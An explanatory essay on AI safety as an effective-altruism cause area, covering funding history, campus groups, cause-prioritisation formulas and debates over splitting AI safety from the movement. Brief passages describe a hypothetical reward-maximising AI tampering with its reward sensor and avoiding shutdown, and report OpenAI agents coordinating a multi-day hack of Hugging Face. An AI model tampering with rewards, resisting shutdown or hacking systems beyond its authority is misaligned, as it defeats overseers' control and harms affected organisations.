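# AI safety and effective altruism: a cause in its own right, a longtermist concern, or a fixation on apocalypse

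## Effective altruism, AI safety and the charge of apocalypse fixation

Effective altruism (EA) is a project and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. People in the movement donate to charities chosen for their results, pick careers on the same basis, and debate which problems deserve funding. One of those problems is the risk that very capable artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Supporters consider reducing this risk one well-chosen cause among several. Critics see the concern as speculation, a distraction from harms that AI already causes, or an obsession with the end of the world.

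The movement's basic reasoning is easiest to follow in global health. Governments in countries such as the United States and Britain will typically spend over $1 million to save one life, while insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life in a poor country for about $5,500 on average. The figures come from *Effective altruism in depth*, by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it. If a distant child's life counts for as much as a neighbour's, a donor does far more good by buying nets. Effective altruists call that premise impartiality, and most of their less familiar conclusions come from applying it further than people usually do.

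### From malaria nets to catastrophic risk

The philosopher Peter Singer made the founding argument for effective altruism in his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Most people think they would have a duty to rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if it ruined a nice suit. Singer argued that they have the same duty to people dying of poverty far away.

Organisations came much later. According to *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. They and some colleagues in finance had looked for good data on what charities achieve and often found none. Two years later the philosopher Toby Ord and two others launched Giving What We Can, a community of people who commit substantial parts of their income to effective charities. Ord had calculated that by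 living like a student on a professor's salary, he could give away about £1 million over his career, enough to cure about 42,000 people of blindness at roughly £24 each. The name "effective altruism" came in 2011, when seventeen people voted to call a new umbrella charity the "Centre for Effective Altruism". They had not intended the charity to have a public presence, but the name caught on.

Concern for animal welfare follows from the same premise, once impartiality extends to other species. Nearly 10 billion land animals pass through American factory farms each year. By the Centre's figures, advocacy against factory farming gets about $97 million, compared with roughly $5 billion for pet shelters. Effective altruists look for large problems that get little money and where more money would help.

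Effective altruists came to focus on catastrophic risks less directly. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that delays to technological progress could prevent many billions of happy future lives, and many effective altruists came to think that a catastrophe that cut off the future would be far worse than a delay. The movement also overlapped with the "rationality community", which had formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and was concerned about severe risks from AI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then persuaded many effective altruists that AI safety was important. Pandemics became a concern at about the same time.

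Early survey data don't quite fit the account of effective altruism as a poverty charity captured by AI enthusiasts. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 813 respondents identified as members and could choose as many causes as they liked. Global poverty was the most popular, at 71%, but 54% already supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (existential risk). Funding changed more than opinion did. Before 2014, GiveWell funded only global health and development. By 2022, according to the EA Forum history, 34.3% of EA funding went to longtermism and existential risk, while about two thirds still went to other causes.

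Much of that money came from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (2025). Its causes include lead poisoning, housing, farm animals, biosecurity and AI. Another large donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, damaged the movement's reputation when his exchange FTX went bankrupt in late 2022 and a court later convicted him of fraud.

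### The terms of the dispute

**AI safety** is research, policy and advocacy that aim to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In the argument over effective altruism, the term mainly refers to preventing catastrophic harm from very capable systems, but engineers also use it for preventing more ordinary failures, such as a self-driving car not recognising a pedestrian.

**Alignment** is the part of AI safety that tries to get a system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky gave the example of a system that learns by maximising a reward signal, as a game-playing program learns from its score. Outside the game, a capable enough system might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoid being switched off. This would formally solve the problem its designers set but be nothing like what they wanted.

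A **superintelligence** is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task that matters. The term does not imply consciousness or malice. In the best-known thought experiment, the system wipes out humanity while making paper clips.

**Existential risk** is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The term would cover a permanent worldwide tyranny, but might not cover a war that killed hundreds of millions if civilisation recovered. Funders often use the broader term "global catastrophic risk", which includes both cases.

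**Longtermism** is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. **Strong longtermism** is the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in our most important decisions. Critics who write "longtermism" often mean the strong version.

**Expected value** is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, or p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …. For example, a hypothetical programme with a 1% chance of saving 100,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 1,000 lives. By this measure it is better than a programme certain to save 900 lives, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

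Open Philanthropy's turn to AI rested on a calculation of that sort. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the companion post on philanthropy, Karnofsky put the chance of it within twenty years at 10% or more. He expected the effects of AI progress to be mostly good, and his rough impression was that the overall likelihood of a globally catastrophic accident was not high. He made the cause a major priority anyway because the stakes were so large. This fits poorly with the picture of people who are sure that doom is coming, though the decision is still open to the complaint that large enough stakes can justify almost anything. Karnofsky also worried that drawing attention to the risk would lead to crude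 portrayals in the media.

### Stanford and the *Washington Post*

In July 2023 the *Washington Post* published Nitasha Tiku's article "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". Tiku began with Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had studied nuclear war and climate change for decades and called himself "an apocalypse guy". In 2018 he and Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, started a first-year class on preventing human extinction, which covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards expected students' concerns about AI to be surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some cared more about AI becoming as smart as humans and destroying humanity.

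The class grew into the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative with money from Open Philanthropy. The funder gave $250,000 in December 2019, according to its *Stanford University* grant page, and $1.5 million over two years from January 2021, the award date on Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* page. It later gave another $630,000, listed without a date on Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support* page. Tiku's "more than $1.5 million" is therefore accurate. But "fixated" is a poor description of the programme, because Open Philanthropy said the $1.5 million was for educating students about global catastrophic risks in general, and the initiative's work has included a study of the nuclear hotline and a reading group on biosecurity, according to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* profile.

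It fits the student group better. Gabriel Mukobi, then an undergraduate, announced Stanford AI Alignment in the summer of 2022 with a drawing of a tree, in which a broad group of students was the soil and the most promising would travel up the trunk into AI safety work. He wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. About 100 students had completed its discussion courses by the time of the article. Tiku counted similar groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. Many had leaders on an Open Philanthropy fellowship that paid up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for group expenses. She put the funder's total spending on a "pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI" at nearly half a billion dollars.

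Edwards doubted both the danger and the way the field checked its ideas. Asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he answered, "Not happening." He said there were too many humans in the loop, and would be for 20 or 30 years. Authors in the field posted drafts on online forums and revised them in response to comments. He found the results readable, but thought the process was no substitute for vetting by experts and called it "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". By 2023 he had softened somewhat. Climate change still seemed to him the bigger threat, but ChatGPT and the pace of new models had persuaded him that there should be room to think about AI safety. Luby went further, and had already reordered his lessons to emphasize the imminent risks from AI. He said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine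 concerns.

An Open Philanthropy employee replied on the EA Forum, under the post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. The employee wrote that the half-billion figure was accurate as a total for AI over eight years, if broader EA and existential-risk work counted as partly about AI, but that under 5% of it had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. The $80,000 was a prorated maximum for someone who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city, and most grants to organisers were much lower. One American group's typical budget was about $7,500, which covered food, books, a few digital services and an annual retreat. These corrections matter because a reader of the article could easily have supposed that half a billion dollars had gone into campus recruitment. Still, 5% of that sum is about $25 million, which is a lot of money for student clubs.

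The computer scientist Timnit Gebru put the complaint that AI safety distracts from present harms most sharply to Tiku. The employee addressed this complaint with a comparison to climate change, where nobody thinks that concern about large-scale sea level rise distracts from this year's storms. Algorithmic bias and AI catastrophe likewise share a cause, the difficulty of getting systems to behave as their designers intend, so the same guardrails may help with both. The comparison works for bias but less well for the dangers Edwards had expected his students to raise, since a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon can do great harm while behaving exactly as its designers intended.

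### Three claims in one charge

The headline's phrase runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that the danger is unreal concerns what machines could do. Tiku called the students' fear "purely hypothetical", and Edwards backed this with a forecast about humans staying in the loop. Events can test that forecast, and so far they have tended to count against it. In an autumn 2026 leader, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, The Economist observed that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios from effective-altruist blogs written years earlier. The resemblance is evidence against calling the whole subject fantasy, but none of the incidents came close to ending humanity, so the question of extinction remains largely open.

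The danger from AI could be real and still get too much money or too many gifted students compared with climate change or malaria. Edwards held something close to this view in 2023. Assessing it requires comparing the sizes of the problems and the money each receives, so a figure such as half a billion dollars means little on its own.

Some critics claim that adherents are moved by something other than evidence. Tiku reported critics who found the movement's claims closer to religion than to research, and she described the free books, travel and stipends. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) attacks the doctrine as a "moral permission structure" for the very rich, but makes an exception for its humbler followers. By November 2026, when Khaleej Times ran AFP's report as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, the accusation of cultishness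 had spread to a dispute with the Trump administration.

A bad motive does not make a belief false, but if grants and friendships bring students into a field, the field's size is weaker evidence that its arguments are good. Mukobi, for example, at first found the extinction theory difficult to believe and cared mostly about ending animal agriculture. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and over the same period he watched AI systems improve quickly. Either could have changed his mind, and the two influences are hard to separate. The article's hint about Karnofsky is weaker. Tiku noted that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law co-founded the AI company Anthropic, but as a commenter in the *Washington Post article about EA university groups* thread pointed out, Karnofsky set out his case for the cause in 2016, before Anthropic existed.

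People can accept some of these claims and reject others, and many do. Luby took the danger seriously without adopting the movement's philosophy. The Economist's leader writers credited effective altruists with foresight about AI and still called the movement dangerous. Much of the public quarrel goes wrong because people respond to an argument about one question with an answer to another. Three questions in particular need separate treatment. The first is whether AI safety is a cause area, meaning one of the problems, or groups of related problems, among which effective altruists divide money and careers, and whether it deserves that place. The second is whether the case for it depends on longtermism, or whether the interests of people alive today would be enough. The third is whether its warnings are exaggerated, meaning stronger than the evidence supports.

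## What makes a problem a cause area, and whether AI safety is one

Effective altruists choose among cause areas, such as global health or factory farming, when they decide where to give money and what to work on. They group problems this way mostly for convenience. Someone who has spent years on malaria grants can judge a tuberculosis grant fairly well but can hardly judge a grant to help caged hens, so a foundation hires staff for global health and gives them a budget.

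AI safety is clearly a cause area in this sense, since effective altruists have donated to it and built careers in it for about a decade. But a cause area is just an entry on a list of problems. It differs from a research field, which consists of shared questions and methods, a social movement, which consists of people organised around common aims, and a moral theory, which is a set of claims about what makes actions right or wrong. People can work on the problem whatever their field, movement or moral theory.

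Effective altruists treat pandemic preparedness as a cause. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, reports biosecurity grants of $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Yet most people in public health are not effective altruists, and pandemics would be just as dangerous if effective altruism were refuted. Similarly, an engineer can work on AI safety without joining the movement, and a flaw in the movement's ethics would not make AI systems any safer.

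The histories differ, though. Public health is much older than effective altruism, whereas Karnofsky found in 2016 that only a few organisations focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI, most of them with ties to the effective altruism community. So it's more reasonable to suspect that the movement's assumptions have shaped AI safety than that they have shaped virology. That doesn't settle whether the problem deserves its place on the list, which effective altruists have a method for deciding.

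### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The method turns the search for large problems that get little money, and where more money would help, into a product of three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The ratios on the right-hand side are, from left to right, scale, tractability and neglectedness. "% of the problem solved" is the denominator of scale and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way, leaving good done per extra dollar.

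Suppose a country loses 1 million years of healthy life to a disease every year, charities spend $20 million a year on it, and a 10% increase in spending would prevent 0.5% of the loss. The scale is 10,000 healthy years for each 1% of the problem solved. The tractability is 0.05% of the problem for each 1% increase in resources. Another $1 million would increase spending by 5%, so it would save 10,000 × 0.05 × 5 = 2,500 healthy years, at $400 each. If charities already spent $2 billion a year, and the scale and tractability stayed the same, the same $1 million would increase spending by 0.05% and save only 25 healthy years.

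The hundredfold drop depends on the assumption that a 1% increase in resources solves the same share of the problem at any level of spending. The share solved then grows with the logarithm of resources, S = k ln R, so an extra dollar adds k/R. This fits many problems reasonably well, because people do the easy things first, but it fits poorly when nobody knows how to work on a problem or when a field needs a minimum number of people to make progress. If extra money makes a problem worse, the tractability ratio is negative, and greater scale and neglectedness increase the harm.

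For a risk, scale is roughly the harm multiplied by its probability. If an AI catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people had a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and reducing the risk by a hundredth would save an expected 800,000 lives. If the chance were one in a million, the same reduction would save an expected 80. Most of the disagreement over scale is therefore about the probability.

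### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky's judgements between 2010 and 2016 show how the method works on a cause whose promoters he distrusted. He first heard about AI risk in 2007 from supporters of the Singularity Institute, a small charity built around the ideas of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think the Institute was a strong choice for a donor.

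Two years later, Karnofsky (2012) explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Institute wanted to design a superintelligence with "Friendly" goals, meaning goals reasonably in line with what humans want. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Institute had succeeded by its own standards, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for the system's safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, arguing that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way and that this one would risk the world on an untested theory.

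He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the user to decide whether to drive it. An "agent" would carry out the highest-scoring action itself. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to do so too, and he saw the Institute as encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind. His best guess was that the Institute's work would have no effect, but he expected any effect it did have to raise the risk of extinction. On his view, the tractability term in the formula was about zero and possibly negative.

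The organisation itself didn't impress him either. It had few notable endorsements, and in 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it lost $118,803 to theft. But he judged the cause separately from the charity. In the same post he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and he advised donors who cared about it to put money aside in a fund. He thought donors shouldn't support the Institute just because it was the only group working on a problem.

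In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky described what changed his mind. In 2012 he had assumed that a topic this important would have experts somewhere, and that they ignored the Institute because they had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and got the sense that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* surprised him more. He had found its message very similar to the Institute's and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it got a great deal of positive attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". After a conference in early 2015, Karnofsky stopped believing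 that experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't shared, and concluded that no academic field was responsible for the question.

This reasoning is sound, since if experts had already refuted the idea, someone would probably have produced the refutation once the book made it famous. But a missing refutation is only weak evidence that the idea is right. Karnofsky also wrote that his growing respect for effective altruists had made him more willing to trust their arguments, and by 2016 he was listing an "echo chamber" among his worries. As a check, Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and had held 25 by the time he made his case. Most of the researchers seemed generally supportive, but most had also spent little time on the question, and a few well-known people whom the staff expected to be very sceptical declined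 to talk.

Technical progress had also weakened his tool argument. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached its answers. Later events have weakened the 2012 view further. Coefficient Giving now cites the rise of agentic coding as a reason for urgency, and mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His complaint about untested theory has held up better, because much current safety research consists of experiments on existing models.

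In 2016, Karnofsky rated the importance of AI risk extremely high, its neglectedness high and its tractability only reasonable. He based its importance on misuse by authoritarians or terrorists as well as accidents, and gave less weight to lost jobs and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually and attract other people's attention. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because if transformative AI was many decades away, it might use methods so different from existing ones that early safety work would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he now saw a real chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and partly because researchers could already name problems to work on, such as designing systems that would not try to seize control of their own reward. He also thought that early grants could build up a group of competent people even if their first results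 were useless. This last argument is hard to test, because a field can grow for years without making AI safer.

### Whether the problem is still neglected

In 2016 Karnofsky knew of only one comparably large private funder, Elon Musk. Funding has grown a great deal since then. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, made $34 million in grants for 2025, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Staff numbers have grown more slowly. By a rough estimate, about 1,100 people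 worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them on technical research, compared with about 400 in 2022.

Counting only Coefficient's own commitments, another $1 million was a 0.6% increase in 2024 and will be about a 0.1% increase in 2026. By the formula, a dollar now does about a sixth as much good as it did two years ago, other things equal. Coefficient argues for spending more on the grounds that other things have changed: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which makes useful work more urgent, and there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is right, money is no longer the scarcest resource in AI safety, and one more capable researcher or founder may do more good than another large donation. Small donors also have little guidance. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) found that Founders Pledge was the only impact-focused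 charity evaluator that covered AI risks, although several grantmakers work in the area.

A full count would also include what companies and governments spend. Karnofsky allowed in 2016 that well-funded AI labs might end up pursuing "essentially all relevant angles" and make philanthropy superfluous. The leading companies now employ safety researchers, and governments, including Britain's, have set up institutes that test new models. All of this makes AI safety less neglected, but a company's pledge can provide less than it appears to. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to alignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. If its total computing power grew about 4.2-fold a year, as the computation used to train leading models was doing, that fixed amount would be less than 0.1% of the total by 2027. Companies also have more reason to fix faults that annoy customers than to fund research that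 might show a product should not be released.

Supporters often reply that safety gets far less money than the effort to make AI more capable. This is true, but neglectedness depends on how much work already goes into the problem. Spending on capabilities belongs under scale, because it can make the danger larger or bring it closer. AI safety is far less neglected than when Karnofsky made his case, though the field is still small for a problem of the size its supporters claim. Even $1 billion is about a fifth of the Centre for Effective Altruism's figure for spending on pet shelters.

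### The objection that effective altruists sped up the danger

The most damaging argument against the tractability of AI safety comes from people who take the danger seriously. They say that effective altruists, in trying to make AI safe, helped start the companies now racing to build it.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years and presented it as the beginning of a partnership. Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board. He was also engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was both an OpenAI researcher and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Dario and Karnofsky lived in the same house. Dario co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT, then left with Daniela and several colleagues around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. According to Moore, Dario had pledged 10% of his income through Giving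 What We Can as a student, though the AFP report in Khaleej Times notes that he now distances himself from effective altruism.

The Economist's leader in the Hindustan Times argued that effective altruists had wanted people who understood the dangers to control AI, but had probably accelerated it by creating more labs and therefore more competition. Karnofsky himself has said that faster progress is bad, other things equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

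The usual reply about OpenAI is that it would have existed anyway. A contributor to the EA Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wrote that OpenAI's Sam Altman had offered Open Philanthropy the chance to join in and would not have minded a refusal. On this account, he wasn't selling a board seat to escape a worse deal with another investor. This is a fair answer to the claim that the grant created OpenAI, and it makes it less likely that the money caused a large speed-up. However, there is little evidence of the benefits. Karnofsky is said to have encouraged the company's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but the thread contains no example of a decision he clearly changed, and such influence is hard to prove on any board.

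Anthropic's founders defended their company differently, arguing that researchers need models close to the state of the art to study those models' safety problems. They meant to stay near the frontier without racing ahead of it. Their research might justify the company if rivals would have built equally capable systems just as soon if Anthropic had not existed. But Anthropic is now one of the leading labs, and its rivals have to keep up with it. The objection seems stronger here than for the OpenAI grant, because the founders brought years of experience in building large models, which is much scarcer than $10 million a year.

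One forum user would gladly accept a 0.001% faster AI race in return for an OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Another thought the true speed-up was far larger, which could make the trade a bad one. Nobody has measured the speed-up or the change in focus. To be consistent, a critic who blames the movement for everything its former members built should also credit it with the safety research and public concern that came from the same people.

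The objection works only if the danger is real, so someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy cannot use it. It also does not remove the problem from the list of causes. But it does mean that donors cannot assume money given in the name of safety makes the world safer, and that grants that help build frontier systems need a much stronger case than grants for studying them from outside.

### Where the money goes and what members prefer

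*EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, is the newest survey of the movement's opinions and drew about 1,850 responses. AI risks and global health tied for the top position. About 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority, with 35% choosing "top priority" for AI and 30% for global health. Biosecurity was close behind on average, though only 15% rated it a "top priority", and animal welfare joined the leading group for the first time. Global health was clearly ahead in 2015, but support for AI has risen steadily since.

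People who are more involved in the movement care more about AI. Pedersen and Moss asked respondents how they would divide the movement's resources, with longtermist causes and global catastrophic risks in a single category. Highly engaged respondents gave that category 38.9% and present-day human causes 29.6%. Less engaged respondents gave them 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Involvement may persuade people, or people who already worry about AI may get more involved, and a survey taken at one time can't show which.

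The money follows a different pattern because a few large funders control most of it. Moore estimated that about $2 billion moved through effective-giving organisations in 2025. Roughly 50% went to global health, 30% to global catastrophic risks (up from 20% in 2024), 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. He used an AI model to help divide the money by cause, and some funders did not share their figures. Still, the estimates suggest that animal advocates have the best grounds for complaint, since their cause got about 10% of the money and survey respondents would on average have given it 24%.

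The growth of AI funding did not obviously come at the expense of the poor. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first described AI and other longtermist priorities as taking funding from global health, but its author stopped endorsing some of the post's observations after readers supplied missing figures, which showed that GiveWell had maintained its funding. Coefficient Giving's total giving also rose by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

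In the same Khaleej Times report, from November 2026, Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that for many years global health and development had received "much more money than AI". He was right about 2025, when global health got about $1 billion and all catastrophic risks together, including AI, got about $600 million. But the lead came from GiveWell, which moved about $490 million, all of it to global health. Coefficient Giving gave about 35% of roughly $1 billion to global health that year, about the same as the $351 million it gave to AI safety.

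The claim that global health gets "much more" than AI is doubtful for 2026. Coefficient's expected AI commitments alone are as large as everything the movement gave to global health the year before. By comparison, GiveWell announced that Coefficient had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. The comparison is rough because some AI commitments will pay out over two or three years, and Coefficient is also increasing its giving to global health. But global health funding would have to grow to well over $1 billion in a single year to still be "much more" than AI funding in 2026.

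## Whether AI safety still belongs to the effective altruism movement

AI safety could be separate from effective altruism in its reasons, its institutions, or how its workers describe themselves. Its reasons are separate if someone who rejects the movement's ethics still has good grounds for doing the work, which depends mostly on whether the case for it requires longtermism. Its institutions are separate if people outside the movement pay the salaries, train the newcomers and run the conferences. Separation in self-description depends only on whether workers call themselves effective altruists.

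People who work on AI safety can have institutional ties to effective altruism without identifying with it, or the reverse. A researcher who dislikes the effective altruist label may depend on a grant from Coefficient Giving, and a committed effective altruist may work in a government office where nobody else has heard of the movement. Both institutions and self-descriptions have shifted since about 2022, and effective altruists disagree about whether this is good.

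### The case for a split

Tom Barnes, in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, proposed that AI safety should grow inside the AI research community, while EA grows in other causes and as a general movement for doing good. Effective altruists would then relate to AI safety about as they do to global health, where they are a small part of a field that would exist without them. A commenter on his post estimated that EA donors spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, well under 1% of the nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health. Barnes called his idea rough speculation, but it is attractive because many more people with the right technical skills work in AI than belong to the EA movement.

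Some people want AI safety to separate from EA because they think EA's reputation harms the field. In *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, Orlowski (2026) attacked the "Claude Constitution", Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, as the product of a misanthropic EA agenda. Anyone defending the document against this sort of attack has to defend EA as well.

In 2023, Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed AI safety experts, most of whom agreed that EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand. But when asked how people outside EA who do important safety work see the movement, the experts gave as many favourable answers as unfavourable ones, and several neutral ones. So the label may have done less damage among colleagues than the advice to drop it suggests. This doesn't extend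 to politicians, whose attacks have grown since the survey.

Others want a split to protect EA from AI. In the discussion of Barnes's post, one commenter had heard global health workers at EA conferences wonder whether they still belonged. Another had asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth applying, and learned that about 10% of attendees would focus on global health. He found that encouraging, but would have hesitated if the share had been half that. People in global health can easily leave, because they have many other organisations to join. A third commenter worried that people who struggle to find work will switch to AI for the money, whether or not the arguments have convinced them.

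Brian Berkey, a business ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who lives frugally and gives to the global poor, also fears this. In 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, he said that EA should be a broad movement but might end up attracting only a small group preoccupied with stopping AI from wiping out humanity. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Global health still tied with AI in the movement's 2024 survey, so the atmosphere at events may have changed more than members' opinions, though atmosphere matters to newcomers deciding whether to come back.

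### Zabel's argument about recruits

In *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023) argued that people can work on existential risk without accepting either idea. She led the Open Philanthropy team that funded longtermist community building, and first wrote the argument as a memo in July 2022.

Many of Zabel's colleagues had come to AI risk in stages, first accepting general ideas about helping others as much as possible and then arguments about the size of the future. That route made sense when an AI catastrophe looked remote, because few people will devote a career to a remote danger without unusual moral commitments. By 2022 Zabel thought the danger might be close. Anyone who agreed with her about the facts then had a much more ordinary reason to act: "you and your loved ones might literally die".

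Zabel asked her readers to imagine waking up with no memory of effective altruism (EA) and hearing the evidence about AI for the first time. They would need to recruit people quickly, and it seems unlikely that they would start with a philosophy of charity, move on to the far future, and only then bring up the danger from AI. She also thought it "a bit dicey", as a matter of honesty, to introduce students to EA while hoping and expecting that they would end up in one particular field.

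She proposed only a medium-sized shift of recruiting effort for a few years, with EA outreach continuing alongside it. She thought the strongest counterargument was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had come to the work through the idea of existential risk alone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because recruiters had mostly led with EA, so most recruits would have come through EA whether or not another message worked better. By the time she published the memo, she thought the pattern had started to change.

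In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) noted that several EA organisations had begun to talk about global catastrophic risks instead of longtermism, and that the funder Open Philanthropy had renamed Zabel's team to match. He was mildly against the change because he thought it might bring in more resources but harm the community's habits of thought and longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes. Someone could share his view and still want AI safety to grow outside effective altruism, where people can have their own reasons for working on it. But when a longtermist organisation stops mentioning longtermism, its reasons become harder to examine.

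### What a split could lose

In reply to Zabel, Ollie Base, who co-wrote the 2023 survey, imagined that effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and just told people that good charities are astonishingly effective, so they should earn money and give it away. They might have raised a lot for bednets, he argued, but they would probably have taken much longer to notice AI. Base added that people have an incentive not to disagree with a funder in public, and that this was one of his reasons for disagreeing publicly.

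Another commenter, Jelle Donders, pointed out that someone who wants to do the most good will take existential risk seriously for as long as it remains a top priority, and can move on if it stops being one. But someone who joined only to reduce existential risk has no similar reason to look elsewhere.

Supporters of EA outreach add that AI safety is still unsettled enough to need this flexibility. Researchers have no reliable way to make advanced AI go well, and some dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power, have attracted serious attention only recently, so people in the field may have to abandon a plan halfway through. They also face unusual temptations of money and prestige from AI companies, and a community that openly discusses what is right can make these easier to turn down. Some of the coming questions are moral ones that engineering won't answer. If AI systems could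 suffer, for example, a person hired to protect humans from them might never ask what humans owe them. Zabel conceded that, from an EA point of view, the welfare of digital minds might one day matter more than preventing misalignment, and that the two aims might conflict.

Some people also fear that AI safety organisations will gradually drift from their original purpose. An organisation that worries about human extinction might drop its moral language so that officials will listen, then work on the smaller problems that officials care about, and then hire specialists in those problems. Each step is sensible, and the organisation always plans to use its influence for the original purpose later. But after a few years, most of its staff may be people who never shared that purpose. Those who worry about this want AI safety workers to keep comparing their projects with the alternatives, including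 work to reduce the suffering of animals in factory farms, where harm is clearly happening.

The fear is reasonable, since charities and political parties do sometimes drift like this, but the EA label gives only limited protection. Bankman-Fried talked constantly about doing good, and several people with close ties to the movement went on to build the AI systems it worried about. The argument also doesn't show that AI safety workers in general should be effective altruists. An aircraft inspector can do excellent work without comparing aviation safety with malaria. But the field does need some people, especially those who choose its projects and hand out its money, to keep comparing AI safety with other causes.

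### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours is a careers charity that grew up in the EA movement. For years it compared causes and advised people on which to enter. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would put its active effort into helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

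80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, so its ranking didn't change when it shifted its focus further towards AGI. According to its article *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, its staff had come to think AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms settled. The charity would do "little to no" research on careers in unrelated causes and less community building for EA. It would still cover biosecurity where AI affected it. Old articles would stay online, and the job board would still list other jobs, but with a higher bar. The charity accepted that other areas would become more neglected and hoped new organisations would fill some of the gap.

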